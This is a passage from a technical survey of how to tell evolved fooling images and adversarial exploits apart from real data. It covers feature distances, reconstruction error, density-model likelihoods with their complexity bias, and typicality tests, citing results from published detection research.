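| Real stripes | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0.5 and 1 | | |
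| Stripes moved by one pixel | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Flat grey | 0.5 throughout | 0.5 and 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

The grey row is closer in pixels, but the moved stripes are closer in features. If brightness were the only feature, both exploits would be at distance zero. The effect also occurs in trained systems. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a one-pixel shift can produce a large error in a network that otherwise reproduces normal images perfectly.

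A blank canvas of average brightness is, on average, closer to a photograph in pixel distance than another, unrelated photograph is. If photographs have the same average brightness and a pixel variance of σ², two unrelated photographs have an average squared difference of 2σ² per pixel, while a photograph and a blank canvas of that brightness differ by only σ². Measuring the distance to the nearest of many photographs reduces this bias but may not remove it.

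### Distances between feature vectors

Most distance measures therefore use a feature vector φ(x), usually the activations in the last layer of a network before the class scores. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the k-th nearest real picture:

1. Compute φ for every training picture and divide each vector by its length.
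2. Do the same for the exploit, which gives a vector z.
3. Sort the training vectors by their Euclidean distance from z. The score is r = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest.
4. Call the exploit far from the data if r exceeds a cut-off that 95% of real pictures pass.

They used k = 50 for the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. Setting k above 1 keeps one odd training picture from making an exploit look close to real data.

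Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual pictures with a summary. For each class c, one computes the mean feature vector μ_c, then a single covariance matrix Σ for the scatter of all pictures around their class means. The distance is

d(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to a displacement in directions where real pictures hardly vary. If two features are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.01, a displacement of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance along the first and 100 along the second.

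Neither measure is reliably better. Sun and colleagues tested both on the same CIFAR-10 network, with the cut-off set to pass 95% of real pictures. Nearest neighbours wrongly accepted 29% of pictures from five other datasets, against 38% for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five, including house numbers (9% against 28%), and much worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%). In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared the measures on 44 ImageNet models, and Mahalanobis distance did better on average, wrongly accepting 42.5% against 48.9% for nearest neighbours. Dividing the feature vectors by their length before fitting the means and covariance lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 34.9%.

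Local intrinsic dimensionality, which *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) applied to adversarial examples, measures how quickly neighbours accumulate as one moves outwards. In an m-dimensional region, the number of points within distance r grows as rᵐ. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest real pictures, the usual estimate of m is

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]

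Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, although the fourth neighbour is equally far away in both cases. The second pattern is typical of a point outside the data, because all real pictures are about equally distant from it. Doubling every distance leaves the estimate unchanged, so the estimate can supplement nearest-neighbour distance but can't replace it.

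### Blank canvases and the choice of encoder

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested such measures on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image that any detector ought to reject. Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image when it used the features of a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet, but rejected them all when it used those of a vision transformer pretrained on a larger set of photographs. Müller and Hein trace the failures to the length of the feature vector. Plain images cause little activation and so produce short vectors, and in many networks a short vector gets a small Mahalanobis distance whatever the picture shows. On three networks, the measure failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests, where failing means accepting at least 10% of the images. Dividing each feature vector by its length eliminated these failures.

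SPOOF images are mostly black canvas, so they could pass as real data under an unnormalised Mahalanobis distance because of their background. Scoring a plain black canvas first would reveal this problem.

Published error rates for these measures also tend to be too high, because they count some correct answers as errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each of several datasets that researchers use as examples of non-ImageNet data. An ImageNet object was visible in 59.5% of the pictures from Places and 25.6% of those from Textures, so a detector was right to accept those pictures as ImageNet data.

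Distances measured in the attacked evaluator's own features deserve particular suspicion. A classifier usually computes its score for class c as w_c · φ(x) + b_c, where φ(x) is the vector of features, w_c is a list of weights and b_c is a constant. A search that raises the score pushes φ(x) in the direction of w_c, which tends to move it closer to real members of the class. A small distance may therefore result from the attack. A large distance is still informative, because raising the score constrains only part of φ(x). AlexNet's last hidden layer has 4,096 features and feeds 1,000 class scores, so φ(x) can move in at least 3,096 independent directions without changing any score.

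An encoder that the search never queried avoids the problem. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that nearest-neighbour distance in the features of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, wrongly accepted 28.3% of out-of-distribution images. A score based on CLIP's match between images and class names accepted 42.7%. The comparison changes both the encoder and the scoring rule, and its test sets include Places and Textures, so it is only modest evidence for DINOv2 in particular. No encoder is independent of a search that queries it, and searches like SPOOF have fooled DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, by querying it directly.

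An independent encoder can also miss an exploit that a person would miss, because a slightly altered photograph is still close to other photographs by most standards. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the measure was ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network from the one supplying the features. It makes sense to compute both distances, using the independent encoder to judge resemblance and the evaluator's own features to look for abnormal activity.

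### Reconstruction error

Another approach is to have a model redraw the exploit and measure how much changes. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code with an encoder E and redraws it with a decoder D. After the autoencoder is trained on real data, its error ‖x − D(E(x))‖² should be small for real pictures and large for others. But if the code is too short, the error is large even for real pictures, and if it is too long, the network can copy anything, so the error can be small for other pictures too.

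Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, avoid a fixed code length by using a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They first mix the picture x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises. The model then removes the noise. At low levels most of the picture survives, and at the highest level the model has to invent a new one, so the amount of noise plays the part of the code length. Graham and colleagues reconstruct each picture from 100 noise levels and measure each error in pixels and with LPIPS, a distance between network features that agrees well with human judgements of similarity. They express every error in standard deviations from its mean on real pictures, and average the 200 results. Their version of LPIPS uses AlexNet's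 features, so it would not be independent for exploits evolved against AlexNet.

With CIFAR-10 as the real data and house numbers as the outside data, the full diffusion method had an AUROC of 0.979. A diffusion model that used one noise level and pixel error alone scored 0.378, and an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.032. The autoencoder separated the two sets almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, because it reconstructed house numbers better than images like its training data. With faces as the outside data, the autoencoder scored higher than the full diffusion method, 0.753 to 0.685.

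Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, derive the condition for such a reversal. For an ideal denoiser trained on real data, the average error on outside pictures minus the average error on real ones is

(U_outside − U_real) + M

U is the variance of the clean picture given its noisy version, so it measures how hard that kind of picture is to denoise. M is never negative and measures how badly a denoiser for real data suits the outside data. If U is 10 for real pictures and 2 for outside ones, and M is 3, the difference is 2 + 3 − 10 = −5, and the outside pictures score as more realistic than the real ones.

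One remedy is to also measure sensitivity, by nudging the noisy picture in random directions and recording how strongly an intermediate layer of the denoiser responds. Combining this with reconstruction error raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the best earlier method. The tests used ordinary image datasets, so the gain on evolved exploits is unknown.

For exploits, the formula implies that reconstruction error partly measures compressibility again. If a model redraws uniform static as flat grey and a typical SPOOF image for ViT-B/16 as pure black, its mean squared error per value is 0.083 for the static but only 0.004 for the SPOOF image, even though it missed every dot. A slightly blurred reconstruction of a detailed photograph could easily have a larger error than that. Smooth CPPN patterns should also be easy to redraw.

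Measuring reconstruction error in features instead of pixels can help. In *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a diffusion model's pixel errors were nearly the same for CIFAR-10 images and images from outside it, while errors in reconstructing a pretrained encoder's features separated the two clearly. The choice of encoder therefore matters here too.

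### Exploits on and off the manifold

An exploit can lie close to real data and still fool the evaluator. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied this with a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, because a program generated it by drawing the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. For any altered letter x, they could search for the program settings that produced the image closest to x. That image is the projection π(x), and ‖x − π(x)‖ is the distance of x from the manifold.

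For ordinary adversarial examples, the projection was almost always the original letter. The distance was therefore about equal to the size of the alteration, so the examples left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Stutz and colleagues found the same for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each picture by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

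A right angle is less remarkable than it sounds, because these pictures have 784 pixels. A random alteration has on average only 50/784 of its squared length inside a given flat 50-dimensional space, so its distance from that space is about 97% of its full length. Random noise would therefore also appear to leave at nearly a right angle, so the measured angle needs to be compared with the angle for noise of equal size. An evolved exploit also has no original picture, so one would have to centre the flat space on the nearest real picture.

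Stutz and colleagues also made on-manifold adversarial examples by changing a generator's inputs instead of the pixels. These examples had to fool the classifier while the true label remained the most probable. On handwritten characters, the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8. Training the classifier on more data made on-manifold examples rarer, along with ordinary test errors, but hardly changed the success of pixel attacks. An exploit close to real data may therefore be an ordinary classification mistake that the search happened to find, and no distance measure will detect it.

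### Fingerprints that match many people

Latent-variable evolution applies the same idea to evolutionary search by evolving the inputs, or latent variables, of a trained generator. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) used it to create fingerprints that each match many people. Phone sensors capture only part of a finger, so a phone stores several partial prints and accepts a match with any of them.

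DeepMasterPrints trained a GAN on real partial fingerprints and evolved its 100 inputs with CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. Each generated print was scored by how many people a commercial matcher accepted it for. The print that scored best on one set of people was then tested on a separate set. With the matcher set to accept 0.1% of pairs of prints from different people, it matched 22.5% of the test subjects. An ordinary stranger's print would match about 1.2%, because each subject had 12 stored prints, each with a 0.1% chance of a false match.

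Bontrager and colleagues had two controls, random noise and unselected prints from their generator. The matcher found no minutiae (the points where ridges end or fork) in the noise. The unselected prints had about as many minutiae as real prints but produced false matches at twice the rate. Part of the exploit's success therefore came from the generator, which seems to have overproduced common features.

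The evolved prints still had around 20 minutiae each, so they were close to real data by this standard, but their latent variables suggest they were not. In some cases the average value was more than three standard deviations outside the range used in training, and the prints were visibly more distorted as a result. A vector of 100 independent Gaussian values normally has a length of about 10 standard deviations, while one whose values have an average magnitude of 3 has a length of at least 30. Latent length is easy to compute and is worth recording for any exploit that comes from a generator. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) extends the method to sets of prints that together cover more people.

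### One image for many captions

A generator that can produce a wider range of images constrains the search less. Stable Diffusion's image decoder has to be able to redraw almost any picture. Freiberger and colleagues used it for their painting-title exploit, one of several they call CLIPMasterPrints, and the evolved images were unrecognisable.

CLIP turns an image x and a caption c into vectors g(x) and f(c) and scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between them, written s(x, c). Freiberger and colleagues looked for an image that maximises the smallest s(x, c) over all target captions, so that it could not do well by matching only a few. They compared three methods, each with the names of the same 25 ImageNet classes as targets:

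- Gradient descent started from random pixels and ran for 1,000 steps.
- Evolution adjusted 3,136 latent variables with CMA-ES for 50,000 generations, using only CLIP's scores.
- Projected gradient descent started from a photograph and could change each colour value by at most 15 levels out of 255.

The table shows how many validation photographs of the 25 classes scored lower with their own class name than the mined image did.

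| Method | Original CLIP | After narrowing the gap | New image, mined after narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Latent-variable evolution | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| Bounded changes to a photograph | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

Each class has 50 validation photographs, so 99.92% is 1,249 out of 1,250. The images also outscored 74% to 89% of photographs in the 975 untargeted classes.

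The altered photograph still looks like a photograph with slight artifacts, but its CLIP vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with the original's, an angle of 73 degrees. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that the image has left the region of real images in CLIP's feature space. The low similarity shows that the image is far from its own original, but it could in principle be close to other photographs. Measuring its distance to the nearest of many real images would settle this. Their claim has some further support, since changes of 10 levels or fewer gave poor results.

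They attribute the exploits to the modality gap, the tendency of CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors to occupy separate regions. Because of the gap, even a well-matched photograph and caption have a similarity of only about 0.3 instead of 1. An image whose vector lies outside the photographs' region, in the direction of the captions, can score higher than every real photograph. Even if the vectors of ten captions were all at right angles to each other, one vector could still have a similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each of them, which is close to the similarity between the real paintings and their own titles.

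To test the explanation, Freiberger and colleagues halved the gap between the average image and the average caption by moving all images and all captions towards each other, each by a quarter of the vector between the two averages. The existing exploits then beat only 1% to 3% of real photographs (middle column), but almost any change to the scoring rule might harm images tuned to the old one. The last column is a fairer test because the search ran again on the altered model. The new images did much worse than the originals, which supports the explanation, although they still beat 39% to 63% of real photographs.

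Freiberger and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the exploits by their visible artifacts. They altered photographs by the bounded method, mixed them with an equal number of unaltered ones, and fine-tuned VGG19 on 60,000 pictures. The classifier labelled 99.01% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. Every exploit in the training and test sets came from the same method, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy on evolved images or on those made from random pixels.

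Another experiment retrained CLIP to assign noise and evolved exploits to an "off-manifold" label. The existing exploit and random noise then scored well below real photographs, but a newly evolved exploit scored about as high as the average photograph. CLIP had learned to reject the examples it saw in training, but not to distinguish real images from off-manifold ones in general.

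## Scoring exploits with density models

A density model learns from real pictures to assign a probability density p(x) to every possible input x, whereas distance measures compare an exploit with particular real pictures. In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues hoped that such a model would expose fooling images. A model of the picture x and its label y together, p(y, x) = p(y | x) p(x), would give p(x) as well as the classifier's p(y | x), so a program could discount a confident label whenever p(x) was low.

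The generative models of the time did not scale to data like ImageNet, so the idea could not be tested. Later models do scale, but they have mostly not worked as hoped. They give static a very low probability, as expected, but often give simple patterns a higher probability than photographs.

### How a model assigns a probability to a picture

The usual unit is bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / d for a picture x with d values. A lower number means a more probable picture. Compressed size has the same unit because an ideal compressor built on the model would need about −log₂ p(x) bits to store the picture. Small differences in bits per dimension mean very large differences in probability. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, which has 3,072 values, a difference of one bit per dimension is a factor of 2³⁰⁷² in probability.

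An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++ goes through the picture in a fixed order and predicts each value from the earlier ones:

p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) …

If the model gave a probability of 1/4 to the value that occurs, that value gets a score of 2 bits. The picture's score is the average over all its values.

A flow such as Glow is an invertible function f that turns a picture x into a list z of equally many numbers, which should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, write its log density as

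log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Take a picture with a single pixel whose brightness averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The flow is z = (x − 0.5) / 0.1, which stretches by a factor of 10. At x = 0.5 the Gaussian density is 0.40, so p(x) is 4.0. One of 256 brightness levels covers 1/256 of the range, so its probability is about 0.016, or 6.0 bits. At x = 0.7, two standard deviations out, the cost is 8.9 bits.

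A diffusion model has no such direct formula. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, review the two usual methods. One treats the denoising process as a flow and adds up its stretching from step to step. The other uses the model's errors. If the model receives x plus Gaussian noise of variance t, and its reconstruction has an average squared error of MSE(t), then

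−log p(x) ≤ (d/2) log(2πe t_max) − ∫ (td − MSE(t)) / (2t²) dt

approximately, where the integral runs from 0 to a large variance t_max. The term td is the expected squared size of the noise, so the integral measures how much of the noise the model removes. Pictures that are easy to denoise therefore get a high likelihood, which already suggests that smooth exploits will do well.

The choice of method can change a score by up to 0.5 bits per dimension. Scores on the two common versions of ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels differ by another 0.3 because one version was shrunk more smoothly. Scores for exploits and controls are therefore comparable only if both are prepared the same way and scored with the same model.

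### Likelihood mostly follows complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and scored twelve datasets, all resized to 32 × 32 pixels. Two of the sets were synthetic: uniform random noise, and images of a single random colour. These are some of the averages from PixelCNN++:

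| Pictures | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.25 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.55 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, held-out pictures | 2.21 |
| Traffic signs | 2.51 |
| Uniform noise | 8.22 |

The model assigned far higher probability to blank images than to new images from the dataset it was trained on, although its training data contained no blank images. Encoding noise with the model took more than the 8 bits per value needed to list the values directly.

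Across all datasets, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size ranged from −0.90 to −0.96, depending on the model and compressor. For models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, the correlation was weaker, from −0.75 to −0.78.

A correlation across datasets could come from something other than complexity, such as colour or subject matter, so Serrà and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They averaged uniform noise over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels and enlarged the result back to its original size. The images ranged from full static, through larger and larger random squares, to a single colour. Log-likelihood rose with each increase in block size, although none of the images contained an object or resembled anything in CIFAR-10.

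Guth and colleagues attribute part of this effect to volume. Suppose a training set contains one plain picture for every million detailed ones, and the detailed ones spread over a region twice as wide in each of 3,072 dimensions. Plain pictures are about 2²⁰ times rarer, but their region is 2³⁰⁷² times smaller, so the density there is about 2³⁰⁵² times higher. In high dimensions, how often a kind of picture occurs hardly affects its density, even under a perfect density model.

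Osada and colleagues looked for the effect in five flow architectures. Simpler pictures produced a z closer to the centre of the Gaussian, where density is highest. The stretching term also rose for simpler pictures in the three architectures where it varies between pictures. They conclude that a flow's likelihood is unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The same bias should raise the likelihood of a SPOOF image. A typical one for ViT-B/16 has 1,816 dots. Even if each dot took 100 bits to encode, the dots would add only 1.2 bits per dimension. With a black background at 0.25 bits per dimension, the total would be about 1.5, and the image would still be more probable than the average CIFAR-10 picture.

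### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting compressed size:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension. A high S means that the picture is unlike the training data.

The subtraction follows from comparing two explanations of the picture. Let M be the density model and M₀ a general-purpose compressor. A compressor that needs |C(x)| bits for x behaves like a model that gives x the probability 2^(−|C(x)|), since short codes, like high probabilities, are available to only a few pictures. If M and M₀ are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

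log₂ [p(M₀ | x) / p(M | x)] = log₂ p(x | M₀) − log₂ p(x | M) = −|C(x)| − log₂ p(x | M)

Dividing by d gives S. A positive value means that the general compressor describes the picture better than the model trained on photographs does.

In the following illustration, the model costs for static and the photograph are rounded averages from PixelCNN++, and the other inputs are invented.

| Picture | Model, bits per dimension | Compressor, bits per dimension | S |
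|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform static | 8.2 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| Broad stripes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Photograph | 2.2 | 3.5 | −1.3 |

The stripes have a higher raw likelihood than the photograph. After the subtraction, S is positive for both the static and the stripes, and negative for the photograph. Even an S of 0.2 bits per value adds up to 614 bits over 3,072 values, or odds of 2⁶¹⁴ to 1 in favour of the compressor.

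The next table gives AUROCs for distinguishing outside pictures from CIFAR-10 pictures with Glow. A high negative log-likelihood, a large file or a high S counts as a sign of an outside picture.

| Outside pictures | Raw likelihood | Compressed size | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single colour | 0.024 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
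| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.931 |
| Faces | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.736 |

Raw likelihood detects static perfectly but is wrong about blank images about 98% of the time, so testing it only on static would hide this failure. For the simplest and noisiest images, it adds almost nothing to compressed size, which needs no training.

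S depends on the quality of both the density model and the compressor. With a smaller Glow, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.765 instead of 0.950. The compressor can matter even more. When Glow was trained on FashionMNIST and tested with handwritten digits as the outside data, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

Osada and colleagues found worse failures using JPEG2000 as the compressor. For a flow trained on house numbers, S had an AUROC of 0.081 with CIFAR-10 as the outside data, so it rated almost all the CIFAR-10 photographs as more familiar than the house numbers. One possible reason is that a weak compressor wastes more bits on detailed pictures, so even an ill-suited density model encodes them in far fewer bits. S still detected uniform static perfectly in that test.

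The same paper also tested an alternative correction that replaces the compressor with a second density model, trained to capture only background statistics. On a flow trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting uniform static was 0.008, which makes it a poor choice for a batch that may contain noise-like exploits.

### Compressed size and S as two axes

Raw likelihood orders pictures largely by complexity, and S puts static and trivial patterns at the same end. Neither alone can tell whether an exploit is noise-like or structured. Used together, compressed size and S separate the cases that each one confuses:

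| | Low S | High S |
|---|---|---|
| Small compressed size | a photograph of a bird in a clear sky | blank canvases, stripes, probably SPOOF images |
| Large compressed size | a photograph of a crowded street | static |

The vertical position shows how much detail the picture has, and the horizontal position shows how well a model of real pictures accounts for that detail. An exploit in the left column deserves a closer look because it may be a plausible candidate. The upper right cell contains both regular patterns and sparse dots, which the shuffling test for compressed size can tell apart.

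Osada and colleagues tested a similar method. They computed each training picture's compressed size and its log p(z) under a flow, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to these pairs, and flagged any new picture whose values fell where training pictures were rare. Unlike subtraction, this doesn't require one bit of compressed size to cancel exactly one bit of likelihood.

With the flow ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was at least 0.919 on all twelve outside sets, which included block-averaged noise at six scales. The method was also nearly perfect on block-averaged noise at 224 × 224 pixels, the size of many exploits. But it was not reliable with every flow. With iResNet, the AUROC was 0.108 on noise averaged over 4 × 4 blocks.

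Most density models take smaller images than the classifiers under attack, so an exploit usually has to be shrunk before it is scored, which can change its position on both axes. Shrinking uniform static from 224 to 32 pixels per side by averaging 7 × 7 blocks lowers its ideal compressed size from 8 to about 5.4 bits per dimension. A lone SPOOF dot adds at most 5 of 255 brightness levels to its block's average, so the shrunken image is nearly black.

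### Cartoons and blurred photographs

Diffusion models produce far more realistic pictures than the models of 2019. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) steered diffusion models towards their most probable pictures to test whether their likelihoods are also better guides to realism.

An ordinary diffusion sampler starts from noise and removes it in small steps, adding a little fresh randomness at each one. A modified version does the same down to a chosen noise level, then stops adding randomness and moves deterministically towards a high-density image. On CIFAR-10, every image made this way was more probable than all 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image.

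The pictures' appearance depended on the noise level at which the method switched. Switching early, at high noise, gave blank images. Switching at moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings with flat areas of colour, although the training data contained no cartoons. Switching late gave blurred pictures.

In a second test, Karczewski and colleagues blurred photographs of faces to various degrees. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 pictures, likelihood and PNG file size had a correlation of −0.97, so smaller files tended to have higher likelihoods. The correlation would probably be weaker for unaltered photographs, because six in seven of the pictures were blurred copies, which widened the range of file sizes.

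Flow models also assign high likelihoods to drawings. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022) reports that DenseFlow, a flow model for ImageNet, gave real photographs an average negative log-likelihood of 3.4 and sketches, which are rare in ImageNet, 1.2 (lower means more likely). The paper also reports that, for 2,000 real photographs, a diffusion model's likelihood correlated poorly with two measures of how crowded a photograph's neighbourhood is in a classifier's feature space. A high likelihood therefore can't be used as a substitute for measuring how close an image is to real data.

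Many CPPN exploits have the flat areas and smooth shading of cartoons, so a diffusion model may well rate them as more probable than photographs. Adding likelihood to the evolutionary objective would then push the search towards blank and cartoon-like pictures. A filter that rejects only improbable candidates would remove static and keep the CPPN patterns.

### Densities from dual score matching

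Guth and colleagues trained a network to output the log probability of an image directly. Ordinary diffusion training teaches a network only the slope of the log probability, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. You can't tell from the slopes near the training images which of two very different kinds of image is more probable, just as you can't tell from the slopes around two separate hills which is higher.

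Their network takes a noisy picture y and the noise variance t, and outputs an energy U(y, t) = −log p(y | t). Training matches two slopes of this energy:

1. The slope with respect to the picture should equal the average of (y − x) / t, where x is the clean picture. This is the ordinary denoising task.
2. The slope with respect to the noise variance should equal the average of d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²).

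The second condition links the noise levels. At high noise, the distributions of all kinds of pictures merge into one Gaussian with a known density. This lets the network compare the probabilities of very different pictures, and it also fixes the normalizing constant. The trained network scored 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while integrating over noise levels would take more than three hours. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave almost the same probabilities, so the scores do not depend much on which photographs a model was trained on.

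The complexity bias remained in ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 grey pixels, where the most probable showed small objects on blank backgrounds and the least probable were full of dense texture. A uniform noise image and a constant grey one were at opposite ends of the probability range. Changing a picture's brightness hardly affected its probability, but raising its contrast lowered it, so exploits and controls should have the same contrast. Guth and colleagues warn that nothing in the training controls the energy far from real data, so the model may not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the method to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

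In contrast, *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports a model, also for 64-pixel ImageNet, that assigns high probability to sharp images and low probability to blurry ones. Some of its least probable test images contain regular geometric patterns. This evidence comes from visually inspecting the most and least probable images, but the model's average likelihood was better than that of Guth and colleagues' model, so a poor fit is an unlikely explanation. It is therefore worth scoring a blank canvas, static, and a photograph at several degrees of blur with the same model before interpreting an exploit's score.

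### Typicality and its limits for single inputs

If blank images are too probable, one could flag images whose probability is unusually high or low. The justification comes from high-dimensional Gaussians. In 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55.4 standard deviations away from it, because there is far more volume at that distance. The shell that contains them is called the typical set. A point at the centre does not resemble the samples, even though its density is higher than theirs.

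A simple typicality test measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the training average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues found that this test detected single-colour images with an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.024 for raw likelihood. The test's AUROC for faces was only 0.458, because faces and CIFAR-10 images have similar likelihoods.

Another version measures the length of a picture's latent vector z in a flow and flags the picture if that length differs from √d. Osada and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.479 for house numbers, whose vectors also have lengths close to √d, about 55.4. They suggest that the flow would place unfamiliar pictures outside the shell of radius √d, but that the simplicity of house numbers moves them back towards the centre, and they happen to land on the shell.

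The tests work better on batches, because averaging reduces the natural spread. As an invented example, suppose photographs average 2.2 bits per dimension with a standard deviation of 0.6. A single exploit at 2.5 is unremarkable, but an average of 2.5 over 100 independent exploits is five standard errors above the expected value. Two pictures are not enough, however, as Serrà and colleagues quote an AUROC of only 0.420 for an earlier typicality test on pairs of house-number images.

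A batch result also doesn't show which exploits are unusual, and a mixed batch can pass by chance. If a quarter of the exploits are static at 8.2 bits and the rest are patterns at 0.2, the average is exactly 2.2 bits. Sorting exploits by encoding before testing reduces this risk.

Real photographs may not have a narrow typical range of density. In the ImageNet test set, Guth and colleagues found that the most probable picture was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the least probable one. Textured pictures have low density, but there are so many possible ones that they occur alongside higher-density pictures. Many exploits could fall within a range this wide.

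### Density scores for synthetic images

No one seems to have published density scores for evolved fooling images, but Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) scored related kinds of images with Guth and colleagues' model in *Shaping Useful Noise*. They wanted to predict which synthetic images are useful for training vision models. They ranked each synthetic image by probability among real ImageNet images, from 0 for the most probable to 1 for the least. The ranks of real images are spread evenly over this range. A collection's score is the average distance its ranks would have to move to become evenly spread, so 0 means they are spread like those of real images, and 0.5 is the maximum.

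The table also gives the FID, a distance between two collections based on the averages and covariances of a trained network's features.

| Collection | Density mismatch | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.500 | 2,145 |
| Untrained generator, random weights | 0.479 | 1,420 |
| Perlin noise (cloudy textures) | 0.427 | 1,922 |
| Fractals | 0.426 | 1,254 |
| Feature visualisations | 0.402 | 1,590 |
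| BigGAN (a GAN trained on photographs) | 0.112 | 566 |
| Untrained generator, high-frequency version | 0.085 | 1,320 |
| Textures with photograph-like statistics | 0.049 | 1,210 |

Feature visualisations are the most similar to exploits here, since an optimiser makes them to activate parts of a network, and they were far from the real profile. The untrained generators resemble unselected controls, and their scores ranged from 0.085 to 0.479 depending on how the researchers set up the random network. An encoding can therefore determine much of a density score before any selection.

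The last row shows that an image can have a realistic density without being plausible. The textures in that row match photographs in their spectrum, colours and wavelet statistics but depict no objects, and they fit the density profile of real pictures better than BigGAN's images did. Their FID to real data was about twice that of BigGAN's images.

Perlin noise and fractals have obvious regularities, but Choi and colleagues group them with Gaussian noise as improbable. Density models may therefore also score some structured exploits as improbable, especially those with fine detail.

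Other density models would probably rank such collections similarly. When Choi and colleagues rescored nine collections with DenseFlow and with a diffusion model, the rankings correlated with the original at 0.89 and 0.91. The estimates settled after a few thousand images, so the 1,000 champions from one MAP-Elites run may be too few. Using several runs would be safer.

For exploits, the ranks are more informative than the mismatch score, because a set of blank canvases that all rank at 0 and a set of static-noise images that all rank at 1 would both score 0.5.

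## Training a detector on known exploits

Distance measures and density models learn only from real data. Someone who already has a batch of exploits can also train a classifier to separate them from real pictures, or add an exploit class to the evaluator itself. Another option, which needs neither exploits nor training, is to use a score from an existing classifier, assuming it will be less confident about pictures unlike its training data.

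### Scores from an existing classifier

A classifier's last layer gives each class c a number o_c, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(o_c) / Σ exp(o_j), where the sum runs over all classes. Two common scores follow from them:

- Maximum confidence is the largest p_c.
- Energy is E = ln Σ exp(o_c).

A low value of either counts as a sign that the picture is unlike the training data.

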